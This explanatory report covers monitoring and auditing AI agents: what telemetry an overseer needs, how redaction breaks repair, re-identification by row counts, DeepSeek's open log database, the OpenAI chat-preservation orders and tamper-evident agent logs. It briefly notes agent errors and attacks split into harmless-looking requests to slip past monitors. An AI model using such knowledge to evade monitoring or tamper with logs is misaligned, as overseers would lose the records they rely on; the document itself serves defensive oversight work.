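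The repair program doesn't need A's name. Whether it receives the raw trace, the comparison facts or the pseudonyms, it makes the same change, setting the filter's owner to "requested". The program that reruns the workflow then looks up the requested customer in the original request.

Pattern redaction and field deletion both left A's address in a notification sent by the workflow, because the address was encoded there. In a web link, for instance, `ana@alder.example` becomes `ana%40alder.example`, which a simple pattern for email addresses can miss. These two versions therefore still identified the customer, even though they had lost the evidence needed for the repair.

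### Results for 240 executions

The main test used three workflows that Xu and colleagues built, with invented customers but real file and database operations. One converts a file, one reconciles customers' totals and one adds up transactions. Each of the 30 groups of runs had one clean run and seven with different faults, making 240 runs, 210 of them faulty. In 20 of the faulty runs the output was correct anyway, so a program that never changed anything would succeed on 20 of the 210.

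The benchmark measured disclosure with a program that ranked 32 possible customers by how much of their identifying data it found in the exported version. Only the requested customer and two others had any records in the workspace. "Uniquely identified" means the requested customer alone had the highest score. "Exposed" means the program found a full identifier or address for that customer, even if other customers scored as high.

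| Version | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Customer uniquely identified, of 240 | Customer exposed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Field deletion | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms for one execution | 210 | 0 | 0 |

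The matcher identifies fewer customers from the raw trace than from most of the redacted versions because of how it scores matches. The raw trace always contains the requested customer's details, but it often contains the two neighbours' details as well, so two or three customers tie for the top score and the matcher can't single one out. Pattern redaction removes the requested customer's plain address and many of the neighbours' details, but it leaves an encoded address that gives the requested customer the top score alone. A person reading the raw trace could tell which customer was requested, because the request includes the customer's name. The exposure column is therefore the better guide to what the raw trace reveals.

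For pattern redaction, the exposure column shows 163 and the other column shows 225. The matcher also scores fragments, such as 12 characters of an account key. A fragment doesn't count as exposure, but it can be enough to rank one customer above the other 31.

A more thorough search identifies the customer in far more traces. A basic search that tried several common encodings uniquely identified the customer in 49 of the 240 pattern-redacted traces. When the search also normalized spacing and Unicode variants and treated "at" and "dot" as symbols, the figure rose to 225. A company that checked its redaction with the basic search would have concluded that about four in five of its exports were safe from unique identification.

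The 70 repairs lost to pattern redaction and field deletion involved two kinds of fault. In 60 runs, the agent delivered the wrong customer's records or mixed in another customer's, and the diagnostic program detected none of these faults. It also missed ten of the 30 faults that changed amounts, because checking a total in the file workflow requires picking out the requested customer's rows, and the traces no longer showed which rows those were. The program still found all 120 faults that didn't involve customer identity, such as incomplete scans and wrong write settings.

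The researchers ran two existing tools for finding personal data, Scrubadub and Presidio, with default settings. Scrubadub preserved every repair, but only because it left the account identifiers in place. Presidio also left enough identifiers to support some of the ownership checks and to reveal most of the customers. The matcher identified nobody from the metadata-only version, which kept fields such as counts, error messages and scan settings, but that version supported only 115 successes. OpenTelemetry also omits content by default, though its standard attributes differ from the benchmark's metadata.

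### Facts the exporter computes, pseudonyms the reader compares

A comparison fact is the result of a comparison that the exporter makes while it still has the full data. For each stage of the workflow, the exporter reports whether all, some or none of the records belong to the requested customer, and how many owners the records have. Between stages, it reports whether the number of transactions changed and whether the total amount stayed the same, changed sign or became a hundred times as large. The field "account matches supplier file: no", which the furniture maker could log for invoice 4471, is also a comparison fact.

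With pseudonyms, the reader makes the comparison. The exporter replaces each customer's identifiers with a token wherever they occur, including inside the encoded notifications, and uses the same token throughout one execution. It derives the tokens with a key that it doesn't share, so a reader can't recover an address by guessing, as they might with a plain hash.

Both methods depend on the exporter being honest, and a customer disputing who caused a loss might have a motive to misreport a comparison.

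The perfect score for comparison facts is also somewhat circular, because Xu and colleagues designed the faults, the facts and the diagnostic program, and the program checks for much the same things that the facts record. They therefore tested a second, independently written program on a separate set of 48 runs, 42 of them faulty. This program lists the permitted changes, keeps the plans that address every irregularity it has found, and chooses the one with the fewest changes. If two plans tie, it does nothing.

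| Version | Correct output, of 42 faulty runs |
|---|---|
| Raw | 42 |
| Pattern redaction or field deletion | 28 |
| Comparison facts | 39 |
| Pseudonyms for one execution | 42 |

The researchers had decided beforehand that a version could have at most two fewer successes than the raw trace. The comparison facts had three fewer, so they missed the threshold. Two of the three failures involved a file that the workflow had split at the wrong character. The facts included the error message but not the setting for that character, so the program couldn't determine what to change.

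In the third failure, the transactions belonged to the wrong customer. The facts showed the same number of transactions before and after the filter but different totals, so the program wrongly inferred that something had altered the amounts. It then found two equally good plans that would have corrected the owner, but each also changed an unrelated setting. Unable to choose between them, the program did nothing. In the raw and pseudonymised versions, the transaction IDs showed that the two sets of records were different, so the same program ignored the totals and made the right repair.

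Comparison facts thus help with the questions their designer foresaw, and a fact without its context can mislead. Pseudonyms let the reader ask other questions, but they make it easier to recognise the same customer in several traces. Xu and colleagues scored how well an attacker could pick out pairs of traces that shared a customer and input data, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the workflow that adds up transactions, the score was 0.96 with pseudonyms that lasted for one execution and 0.66 with comparison facts. In the other two workflows, both methods had the same score, 0.88 in one workflow and 0.50 in the other. Other data in the traces may explain some of these results, since the researchers didn't separate the causes.

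Pseudonyms that stayed the same across all runs scored a perfect 1 in all three workflows. An overseer would need something like them to tell whether the agent keeps failing the same customer. But anyone else who obtained the traces could also use the pseudonyms to build a profile of that customer, and would need only one outside clue to identify them.

### Identification by row count

None of the 15 versions withstood an attack that didn't use names. Each version included the number of rows that the customer filter had selected, and an attacker who knows how many records each customer has can match that number to a customer. If A is the only customer with 64 records, a trace of a correct run for A contains the number 64, which identifies A.

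This attack uniquely identified the requested customer in 97 of the 240 runs for every version, from the raw trace to the metadata alone. It requires fairly ordinary knowledge. For example, a rival timber merchant that knew how many invoices Northfield sends each month could try it on the furniture maker's telemetry.

To block the attack, Xu and colleagues removed seven fields, all counts of rows, bytes or keys, from the version with comparison facts. The attack then found no match in any of the 240 runs, and the original diagnostic program, which kept the comparisons, still succeeded on all 210 faulty ones. The researchers did not test the reduced version with the second program, which had already performed worse when context was missing.

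The benchmark's result covers only exact row counts. OpenTelemetry's standard attributes include token counts, and spans have durations. Both are probably larger for a customer with a long file, so an attacker may still be able to use them as a rougher clue after the row count is removed.

### Identifiers in formats nobody listed

Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonymising program for the same identifier formats that their matcher searches for, so the zeros for pseudonyms show only that the program covered those formats. Real records also contain nicknames, misspelt names, delivery addresses and remarks like "the timber yard by the station". The benchmark did not test an attacker who used a language model or further background knowledge to interpret such clues. Its customers and faults were synthetic, and the list of permitted changes was short, which makes repair easier than in a large commercial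 system.

A smaller test used traces from 144 runs in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, read a ticket and called the tools itself. The results showed the same contrast. From the comparison facts, the original diagnostic program detected all 36 ownership faults, and the matcher uniquely identified no customers. From the pattern-redacted and field-deleted versions, the program detected none of the faults, while the matcher uniquely identified 113 and 137 customers, respectively.

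The agent's own activity also exposed customer data. Field deletion removes the columns known to hold this data, but the agent had copied it elsewhere. A matcher limited to the agent's explanations, tool calls and tool responses still found the requested customer in 127 of the 144 field-deleted traces. In four of nine runs where the filter had returned only another customer's rows, the agent then addressed a simulated notification to that other customer. Catching this error requires a further check comparing the customer in the request with the recipient of the message.

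### Choosing the comparison before the fields

A company usually redacts data by listing sensitive fields and deleting them. Xu and colleagues' results support instead deciding first which comparison the overseer has to make, then exporting either the result of that comparison or pseudonyms that let the overseer make it. Other studies from 2026 suggest that this rule holds fairly widely, though it isn't sufficient by itself.

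The closest parallel is *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026), in which simulated agents had to update one record, such as an order. In 216 of 312 runs, the researchers planted a reference to the wrong record at one step. The later steps all worked properly, so the agent updated the wrong record, and a final check reported the mismatch. The researchers then tested whether five leading language models could detect if a run had failed and identify the step where the fault began.

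With the full record, the models found the right step in between 33.8% and 97.2% of cases. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, they still detected nearly every failure but found the right step in at most 0.5% of cases. When the researchers removed only the reference that each step had selected, no model found the right step in any case. An overseer in this benchmark has to compare the reference a step selected with the record the task required, which is impossible when the selected reference is missing.

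Detection still worked after redaction because the final check had already compared the intended record with the one that changed, and its verdict, in effect a comparison fact, remained in the telemetry. In Xu and colleagues' wrong-customer runs, the redacted versions contained no such verdict, and the diagnostic program missed the fault.

Zhu and Pu also gave the models records in which two different faults had left identical evidence, so nobody could determine the origin. Even when instructed to answer only if the evidence was sufficient, two of the five models named a single step every time. Removing too much data from a trace can therefore lead to a confident accusation against the wrong component or supplier, which may be worse for an investigation than no answer.

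Some overseers don't need customers' identities. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) studies a method for working out which agent in a group wrote which part of a text. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders barely affected the results. Ordinary pattern redaction is adequate for this task because the method compares how agents produce text.

The effect of redaction can also differ between data sets within one task. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tried to link separate attacks on AI agents to the same attacker. Redacting what the agents sent to their tools made little difference on the main data set, where the order of the tool calls was the main clue. It weakened the results on traces from one agent framework, where the method relied partly on the kinds of resources the agents requested. The study recommends keeping the order of tool calls and, where the rules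 allow, a minimal extract or summary of the prompts.

A company may want to protect its working methods instead of its customers. *RedAct* (2026) rewrites traces so that others can't easily learn an agent's procedures from them. It removed 70.6% of the items that mattered most and kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the audit evidence, such as tool names and final answers. This supports the rule less strongly, because counting the surviving fields doesn't show whether an overseer could use them to find or repair a fault. Rerunning the workflow, as Xu and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

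Having the data doesn't guarantee a diagnosis either. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five systems of cooperating agents. The best model named the right type of fault in only 24.8% of cases when given a condensed trace that included extracts of inputs and outputs. Several of the faults can be recognised only by comparison with a normal run. Adding a fault-free run of the same task raised detection of one of them, an oversized response, by up to 55 percentage points. It did not solve the case of a safety check that had let through a forbidden request, because recognising that fault requires comparing the request with the policy.

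For invoice 4471, the vendor could start with four facts. The account on the invoice doesn't match the supplier file, the amount does match the purchase order, the new account came from an incoming email, and no separate approval named that account before the payment. With these facts, the vendor could find the missing check without learning Northfield's name, its prices or either account number. If the vendor later has an unforeseen question, such as whether the agent had paid the same account before, the furniture maker can look it up in the original record and answer yes or no, if it hasn't deleted the record.

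## Stored chat logs that reached outsiders: DeepSeek's open database and the court orders against OpenAI

If the furniture maker keeps its original records to answer the vendor's later questions, other people may obtain them too. DeepSeek left a log database open to the internet in January 2025, and a court ordered OpenAI to hand over stored chats later that year. Both cases mainly concern conversations between people and chatbots, but an agent's prompts and answers can be stored in the same kinds of log.

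### A million log lines without a password

After the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, the cloud-security firm Wiz examined the company's systems from the outside and within minutes found a database that required no password. Wiz had first found about 30 internet-facing subdomains, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot page and the documentation. It then checked for open network ports beyond the two that websites normally use and found two more. Both led to the database, which ran on ClickHouse, software that companies often use to store logs.

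One table, `log_stream`, held more than a million entries.

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | The time of the entry, going back to 6 January 2025 |
| `span_name` | References to DeepSeek's internal services |
| `string.values` | Plain-text logs, including chats, API keys and details of the back end |
| `_service` | The DeepSeek service that wrote the entry |
| `_source` | The origin of the request, again with chats and keys, and with directory structures |

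An API key is a password that a program uses to call a service. The column names suggest ordinary telemetry, but with the content included, which is off by default under OpenTelemetry's conventions. Wiz alerted DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. According to Fortune (2025), Wiz published its findings on Wednesday, 29 January, so the entries covered about three weeks at most. Wiz did not report how many people the logs concerned or whether anyone else had found them first.

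The open database also threatened the integrity of the logs, because it ran commands that visitors typed into a web page. Wiz ran `SHOW TABLES`, which lists the tables, and avoided anything more intrusive. It described the access as full control over database operations, so an intruder could presumably have used other standard commands to copy entries, insert invented ones or delete real ones. Depending on the settings, an intruder might also have been able to read other files on the server, including ones containing passwords.

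An intruder could therefore have copied the chats and then deleted any entries that recorded the visit. They could also have added a conversation that never took place. To prove that nobody had done either, DeepSeek would have needed a separate record that an intruder couldn't change.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. Other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users, and the most direct evidence of that would be in the logs of its answers.

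In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its users' conversations. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who oversees the exchange of evidence, refused. The publishers tried again on 12 May, accusing OpenAI of destroying data, and the next day Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI denied the accusation and complained that it had no chance to answer it.

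OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order stopped these deletions for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It also covered business customers who use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other companies' software. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with a zero-retention agreement were exempt.

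Wang was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation afterwards. If six in every 100,000 chats reproduced an article, and users deleted half of those but only 10% of the rest, the rate among the remaining chats would be about 3.3 in 100,000. Even a very large sample of the remaining chats would therefore show little more than half the original rate of copying.

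In its June objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had no evidence that users behaved this way. It already kept tens of billions of chats, which it thought were plenty for a sample. It also argued that the order was disproportionate, because preserving data that was almost entirely irrelevant would override the choices of hundreds of millions of people. Its best argument was that API customers can't pick out individual logs for deletion under the standard 30-day policy, so they couldn't have been deleting logs to hide what they had done. Wang still kept the order in force for the API.

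Wang approved OpenAI's proposal to test the disputed claims about deleted chats by comparing a sample of chats marked for deletion with a sample of the others. The results are blacked out in the public version of the publishers' later court filing.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, 136 days after the order. It kept some data dating from April to September because the publishers still wanted it, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could open the stored data, but a chat that a user deleted in June 2025, expecting it to be gone by July, may still have been stored.

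### Twenty million conversations as evidence

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. The publishers expected to receive the whole sample, but OpenAI maintained that it had offered the sample only to be searched for relevant chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details.

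In December, OpenAI (2025) appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It cited an estimate by the publishers and their expert that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats had a specific connection to the publishers' articles. In a sample of 20 million, that is between 200 and 1,200 chats. OpenAI proposed to find these by searching for keywords and for runs of words that also appear in the articles. Automatic classifiers would label the remaining chats by topic or purpose, so that nobody outside OpenAI would need to read them.

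Wang had already rejected the argument that the remaining chats were irrelevant, and MediaPost quotes her finding that the publishers had never conceded that they were. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair use, an exception to copyright, based partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. A chat about a recipe is evidence for that claim, which the publishers wanted to test for themselves. Wang also considered the demand proportionate, since OpenAI held tens of billions of chats and would remove identifying details from the 20 million.

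Like Xu and colleagues' comparison facts, OpenAI's proposal would work only if the holder of the data were honest, which is hard to assume of an opponent in a lawsuit. The publishers called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext in a letter to the court (News Plaintiffs, 2025). They also worried that agreeing on search terms would reveal their lawyers' preparatory work. OpenAI pointed out that both sides had used such searches elsewhere in the case without this objection.

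On privacy, OpenAI relied on an appeals court's ruling that a lower court was wrong to order the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls without first limiting it to the relevant ones. OpenAI also complained of a double standard. The Times had claimed reporters' privilege over logs of its own use of OpenAI's models, and Wang had refused to make the paper hand them over, whereas ChatGPT's users had no opportunity to object.

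Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. He thought the users' privacy interest was weaker than in the wiretap case, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. This reasoning would apply much less well to any deleted chats that OpenAI had kept only because of the May order. Stein also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome option. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his conclusion that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That is the test on such an appeal, so he didn't have to decide whether OpenAI's plan would have been better.

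### What a chat reveals without names

OpenAI's process removed names, contact details and numbers that identify people. In its appeal, OpenAI said the process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, source code or a trading strategy.

An invented message from the furniture maker's bookkeeper shows what can survive:

> I do the accounts at [COMPANY], the only furniture maker in [PLACE]. We owe our timber supplier for three months and can't cover wages in December. I haven't told the owner, who is my brother-in-law. How do I start?

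A stranger would learn about the company's finances but probably couldn't identify the company. A supplier owed three months' payments would recognise it immediately and also learn something about the bookkeeper's family. OpenAI cited a well-known example from 2006. AOL published searches by 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches.

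AOL published its data for anyone to download, whereas the ChatGPT logs went to lawyers and experts under a court's protective order. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. These measures limit who can exploit a clue like the bookkeeper's, but they don't remove it from the logs.

Removing more data made the logs harder to use as evidence. According to the publishers' July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool to which it had added extra layers. Wang put this at more than a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complained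 that this version still hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles. News stories contain many names, so a tool that removes names from chats will also damage the passages that someone needs to compare with the original articles.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. They say it had built tools to look for their articles in chats, and that by June 2023 it had a set of 78 million chats with identifying details already removed. If so, OpenAI's warnings about the cost of preparing 20 million would be hard to defend. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million logs.

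The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say that more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample had disappeared before OpenAI delivered it, and that OpenAI replaced them, along with another 731,402 that it attributed to a processing error. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduces their work. OpenAI had told the court in June 2025 that it was preserving text from ChatGPT's consumer versions and the API. In August 2026, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

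The court appears not to have ruled on the sanctions by the end of 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were also waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle the main copyright questions without a trial.

### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

A provider can't leak or hand over a conversation it never stored. In its 2025 statement on the preservation order, OpenAI promises not to log prompts or the model's answers for business customers with a zero-retention agreement. The order therefore didn't affect these customers.

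The promise covers content and doesn't mention metadata, such as which account sent a request and when. Anthropic relied partly on metadata to identify the companies it accused of distilling Claude, so a provider that stores no content might still notice thousands of accounts acting together. But that provider couldn't go back and read their prompts, which Anthropic needed in order to describe what DeepSeek had asked.

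A monitor can check a request while the model is handling it, without the provider storing the text afterwards. But if the provider keeps no logs and learns of a new kind of attack in March, it can't search February's traffic for earlier victims. It may also miss an attack that someone splits into 50 harmless-looking requests, because it can't go back and examine them together. And if a safeguard wrongly stops the furniture maker's agent, the provider has no copy of the request to help it find out why.

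Zero retention also removes a check on the customer. If the furniture maker deletes the record of an embarrassing payment from its own log, the provider's copy might be the only independent evidence of what the agent received and wrote.

A provider therefore has a reason to make exceptions for safety, especially with models that could do serious harm. OpenAI's ordinary 30-day deletion rule for ChatGPT already allows it to keep a chat longer when legal or security reasons require it. Its 2025 description of zero retention mentions no such exception, but that was a short public summary, and a customer's rights depend on the contract.

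If the provider made an exception only for runs that its monitor flagged, most of the stored runs would be harmless, as in the earlier example of a service with a million runs a day, and there would be no record of the bad runs that the monitor missed. Storing only the monitor's verdicts would expose very little, but nobody could later separate the real alarms from the false ones. Storing every run for a few days would leave time to investigate, but customers shouldn't mistake a short retention period for no retention.

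Flagged runs may also come disproportionately from customers with sensitive work. A monitor is probably more likely to flag an agent for suspected fraud if it handles bank account changes than if it plans menus. The provider could then end up storing just the conversations the furniture maker most wanted to keep private.

### How long to keep a record

Most companies will keep some logs and must decide for how long. Keeping them longer helps with incidents discovered late, such as OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning traces, which it found by searching past training runs. But it also increases the amount of data an intruder could take.

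In the invented figures below, the furniture maker's agents carry out 200 runs a day. The last column shows how many of every 100 bad payments the company discovers before it deletes the record.

| Retention period | Records in storage | Bad payments discovered in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6,000 | 55 |
| 90 days | 18,000 | 85 |
| 365 days | 73,000 | 97 |

Keeping records for 90 days instead of 30 adds 12,000 records and preserves the evidence for 30 more bad payments, or 400 extra records per payment. Extending the period from 90 days to a year adds 55,000 records but covers only 12 more bad payments, or about 4,600 records per payment. Whether a longer period is worthwhile depends on how much a typical bad payment costs and how much harm a leaked record would do. Where European law sets a minimum period, the company may have to keep the records for at least that long.

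The last column is the hardest to estimate. A company can look up how long it took to discover past incidents, but its figures probably omit the slowest discoveries, because it had already deleted the evidence needed to confirm them. It should probably keep records for somewhat longer than its own history suggests.

People also find new reasons to read stored data. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data or keep it longer than it needed. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's position in court, though many users do want to be able to return to old conversations.

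A company can keep different records for different periods. The furniture maker could delete full reasoning traces after 90 days and keep a short log entry for several years, with the payment's reference and the result of the account check. If someone reported a suspicious payment, it could suspend deletion for that supplier's records alone, provided its system could pick them out. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it had no existing way to preserve only the chats that mentioned the publishers' work. The publishers dispute this. The order that followed covered everyone's chats.

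Some data is unsafe to store for any length of time. A thief could have used the API keys in DeepSeek's log as soon as the software recorded them, and an investigator tracing a request to a key would have needed only a label for that key.

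## Tamper-evident logs for agents: from Certificate Transparency to the Agent Flight Recorder

A careful edit to an ordinary database, such as the one DeepSeek left open, may leave no trace. A tamper-evident log ties its entries together mathematically, so that anyone who kept a small piece of the original can detect a later change. Most of the techniques are decades old, and in 2026 several groups of researchers adapted them to AI agents.

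### Chaining the entries for invoice 4471

A hash function turns data of any length into a hash of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, produces 32-byte hashes, and there is no publicly known way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows a four-entry log for invoice 4471, with invented hashes cut to four characters. Suppose someone later edits entry 2 so that the supplier file seems to have held the new account number all along.

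| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash after editing entry 2 and repairing the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice gives account 61847718 | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| 2 | Supplier file gives account 61093302 | 27e8 | e19c |
| 3 | m.okafor confirms in the chat window | b05d | 4a70 |
| 4 | Agent pays £8,240 to account 61847718 | 63fa | d836 |

After the edit, entry 3 still contains 27e8, but the hash of entry 2 is now e19c, so anyone who recalculates that hash will notice the mismatch. The editor can put e19c into entry 3, but this changes the hash of entry 3, and entry 4 no longer matches. Once the editor has repaired entry 4 too, the chain contains no errors, but it ends in d836 instead of 63fa. An accountant who wrote down 63fa on the day of the payment can tell that someone has rewritten the log, but without that outside copy, nobody could tell the repaired chain from an original.

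A digital signature shows who produced a piece of data. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the furniture maker signs 63fa and gives it to the accountant, it can't plausibly deny later that this was its log. But the furniture maker can still sign d836, so the signature exposes its rewriting of the log only if somebody else kept the signed 63fa.

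### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

To check entry 2 against the final hash of a chain, a reader needs all the later entries too, which is slow in a long log and exposes other people's business. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

```
            root
          /      \
        P          Q
      /   \      /   \
     a     b    c     d
     |     |    |     |
     1     2    3     4
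```

Here a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four entries' content. P is the hash of a and b together, Q is the hash of c and d, and the root is the hash of P and Q. Editing entry 2 changes b, P and the root, but not a, c, d or Q.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the furniture maker sends it with a and Q. The reader hashes the entry to get b, combines a and b to get P, and combines P and Q to get the root. If the result matches a root that the reader already trusts, the log contained this exact entry. This method, called an inclusion proof, reveals nothing about the other entries except hashes. The proof stays short because doubling the log adds only one hash. For a log of 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, it is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

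A consistency proof shows that new entries were added to a log without changing or removing the old ones. If the four-entry log grows to eight entries, the old root is the hash of the left half of the new tree. The company sends the hash of the right half, and a reader who kept the old root combines the two. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. If the old log doesn't exactly fill the left half of the new tree, the proof needs more hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives a formula for the maximum, which is 21 hashes for a log of 1,048,576 entries.

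### Keys that can't rewrite the past

If a signing key sits on the same computer as the log, an intruder can rewrite the log and sign the new version. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing records of agents' work, credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with applying forward-secure hashing to this problem. In their 1999 paper, they aimed to protect entries written before a break-in.

In a simple version, the software uses a secret key to calculate a check code for each entry. It then hashes the key to make the next one and destroys the old key. A trusted person keeps the first key elsewhere and can use it to recalculate every later key and check every code.

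An intruder who breaks in just before entry 500 finds only the key for entry 500. They can't reverse the hash function to recover the key for entry 499, so they can't forge a valid code for an altered version of that entry. But they can write whatever they like from entry 500 onwards. They can also delete old entries, and if they remove the last fifty and stop the log there, a reader who doesn't know how long it was may not notice.

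### Certificate Transparency and its watchers

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees in this way for years to protect web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to that site. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue a certificate for the site to an impostor without the bank knowing.

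Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse certificates that don't have one. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't provide it, that is evidence of wrongdoing or a fault.

The logs don't prevent bad certificates, and they help only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, without its permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of them from outside reports shortly before publishing the account on 4 September 2025. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the certificates. Cloudflare runs transparency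 logs itself, but admitted that it had "failed three times" to monitor its own certificates, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. One reason was that its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to numerical addresses.

A dishonest log operator can also keep two versions of the log, showing the bank a tree without the impostor's certificate and the impostor's victims a tree that includes it. Each version can pass its own inclusion and consistency proofs, so the bank and the victims would discover the deception only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem, leave its solution to other work, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

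*Right to History* (2026) proposes the same approach for agents' actions. But certificates are meant for public use, whereas an agent's log is mostly private. Northfield Timber would be an ideal watcher for the furniture maker's log, because it knows its own account number and would immediately recognise a payment to the wrong one. However, the furniture maker can publish only the roots, not its payments. The roots let people check an entry if they receive it later, but they don't show a watcher what the entries say.

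### What the Agent Flight Recorder saves and publishes

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes such a system. The system intercepts an agent's tool calls and saves an eight-field event for each action. The event for paying invoice 4471 might contain the following.

| Field | Content for the payment |
|---|---|
| Intent | The payment the model proposed, with its arguments |
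| Policy evaluation | The rules that the software checked, their version and the verdict |
| Human approval | m.okafor, the question shown in the chat window and the time |
| Execution | The exact call sent to the payment tool |
| Effects | Payment pay-0391, or an error |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the invoice and email the agent had read |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program and the payment tool |
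| Delegation provenance | Empty here, but otherwise the agent that asked for the payment and what authority it passed on |

The recorder leaves out the reasoning trace. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that traces vary between models and versions, raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be off limits under a model provider's contract. An investigator could still trace the event to the email about a change of bank, but would not see the sentence in which the agent used that email to dismiss the mismatch.

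The recorder puts the full content of each event in an encrypted store. The log itself holds the content's hash, with some unencrypted details such as the tool's name and the time. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry. After every 100 events, in the standard setting, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and joins its root to the result for the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_(t−1))

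Here H is the hash function, M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, and ∥ denotes concatenation. If someone removes a whole batch, the check on the next batch fails.

The recorder then publishes R_t on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and no single company can rewrite. Publishing a hash outside the operator's control is called anchoring. No invoice data reaches the blockchain. The recorder signs the transaction that publishes each root, not the individual events, so the signature identifies the recorder but doesn't authenticate Okafor's approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that, in real use, the approval field carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, which Okafor's click in the chat window didn't provide.

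A blockchain is not always necessary. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists trusted timestamping services and transparency logs among the alternatives, and warns that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral third party. The furniture maker and Northfield could agree on a neutral third party in advance, or the furniture maker could email each day's root to Northfield's accountant.

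### How well it detects tampering, and at what cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events in four ways, each at ten positions. The table shows how many of the ten attempts each configuration detected. A fork, in the last row, is a second version of the log that starts out the same and then diverges.

| Type of tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With anchoring added |
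|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleting an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordering events | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forking the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained its hash. None of the configurations raised a false alarm.

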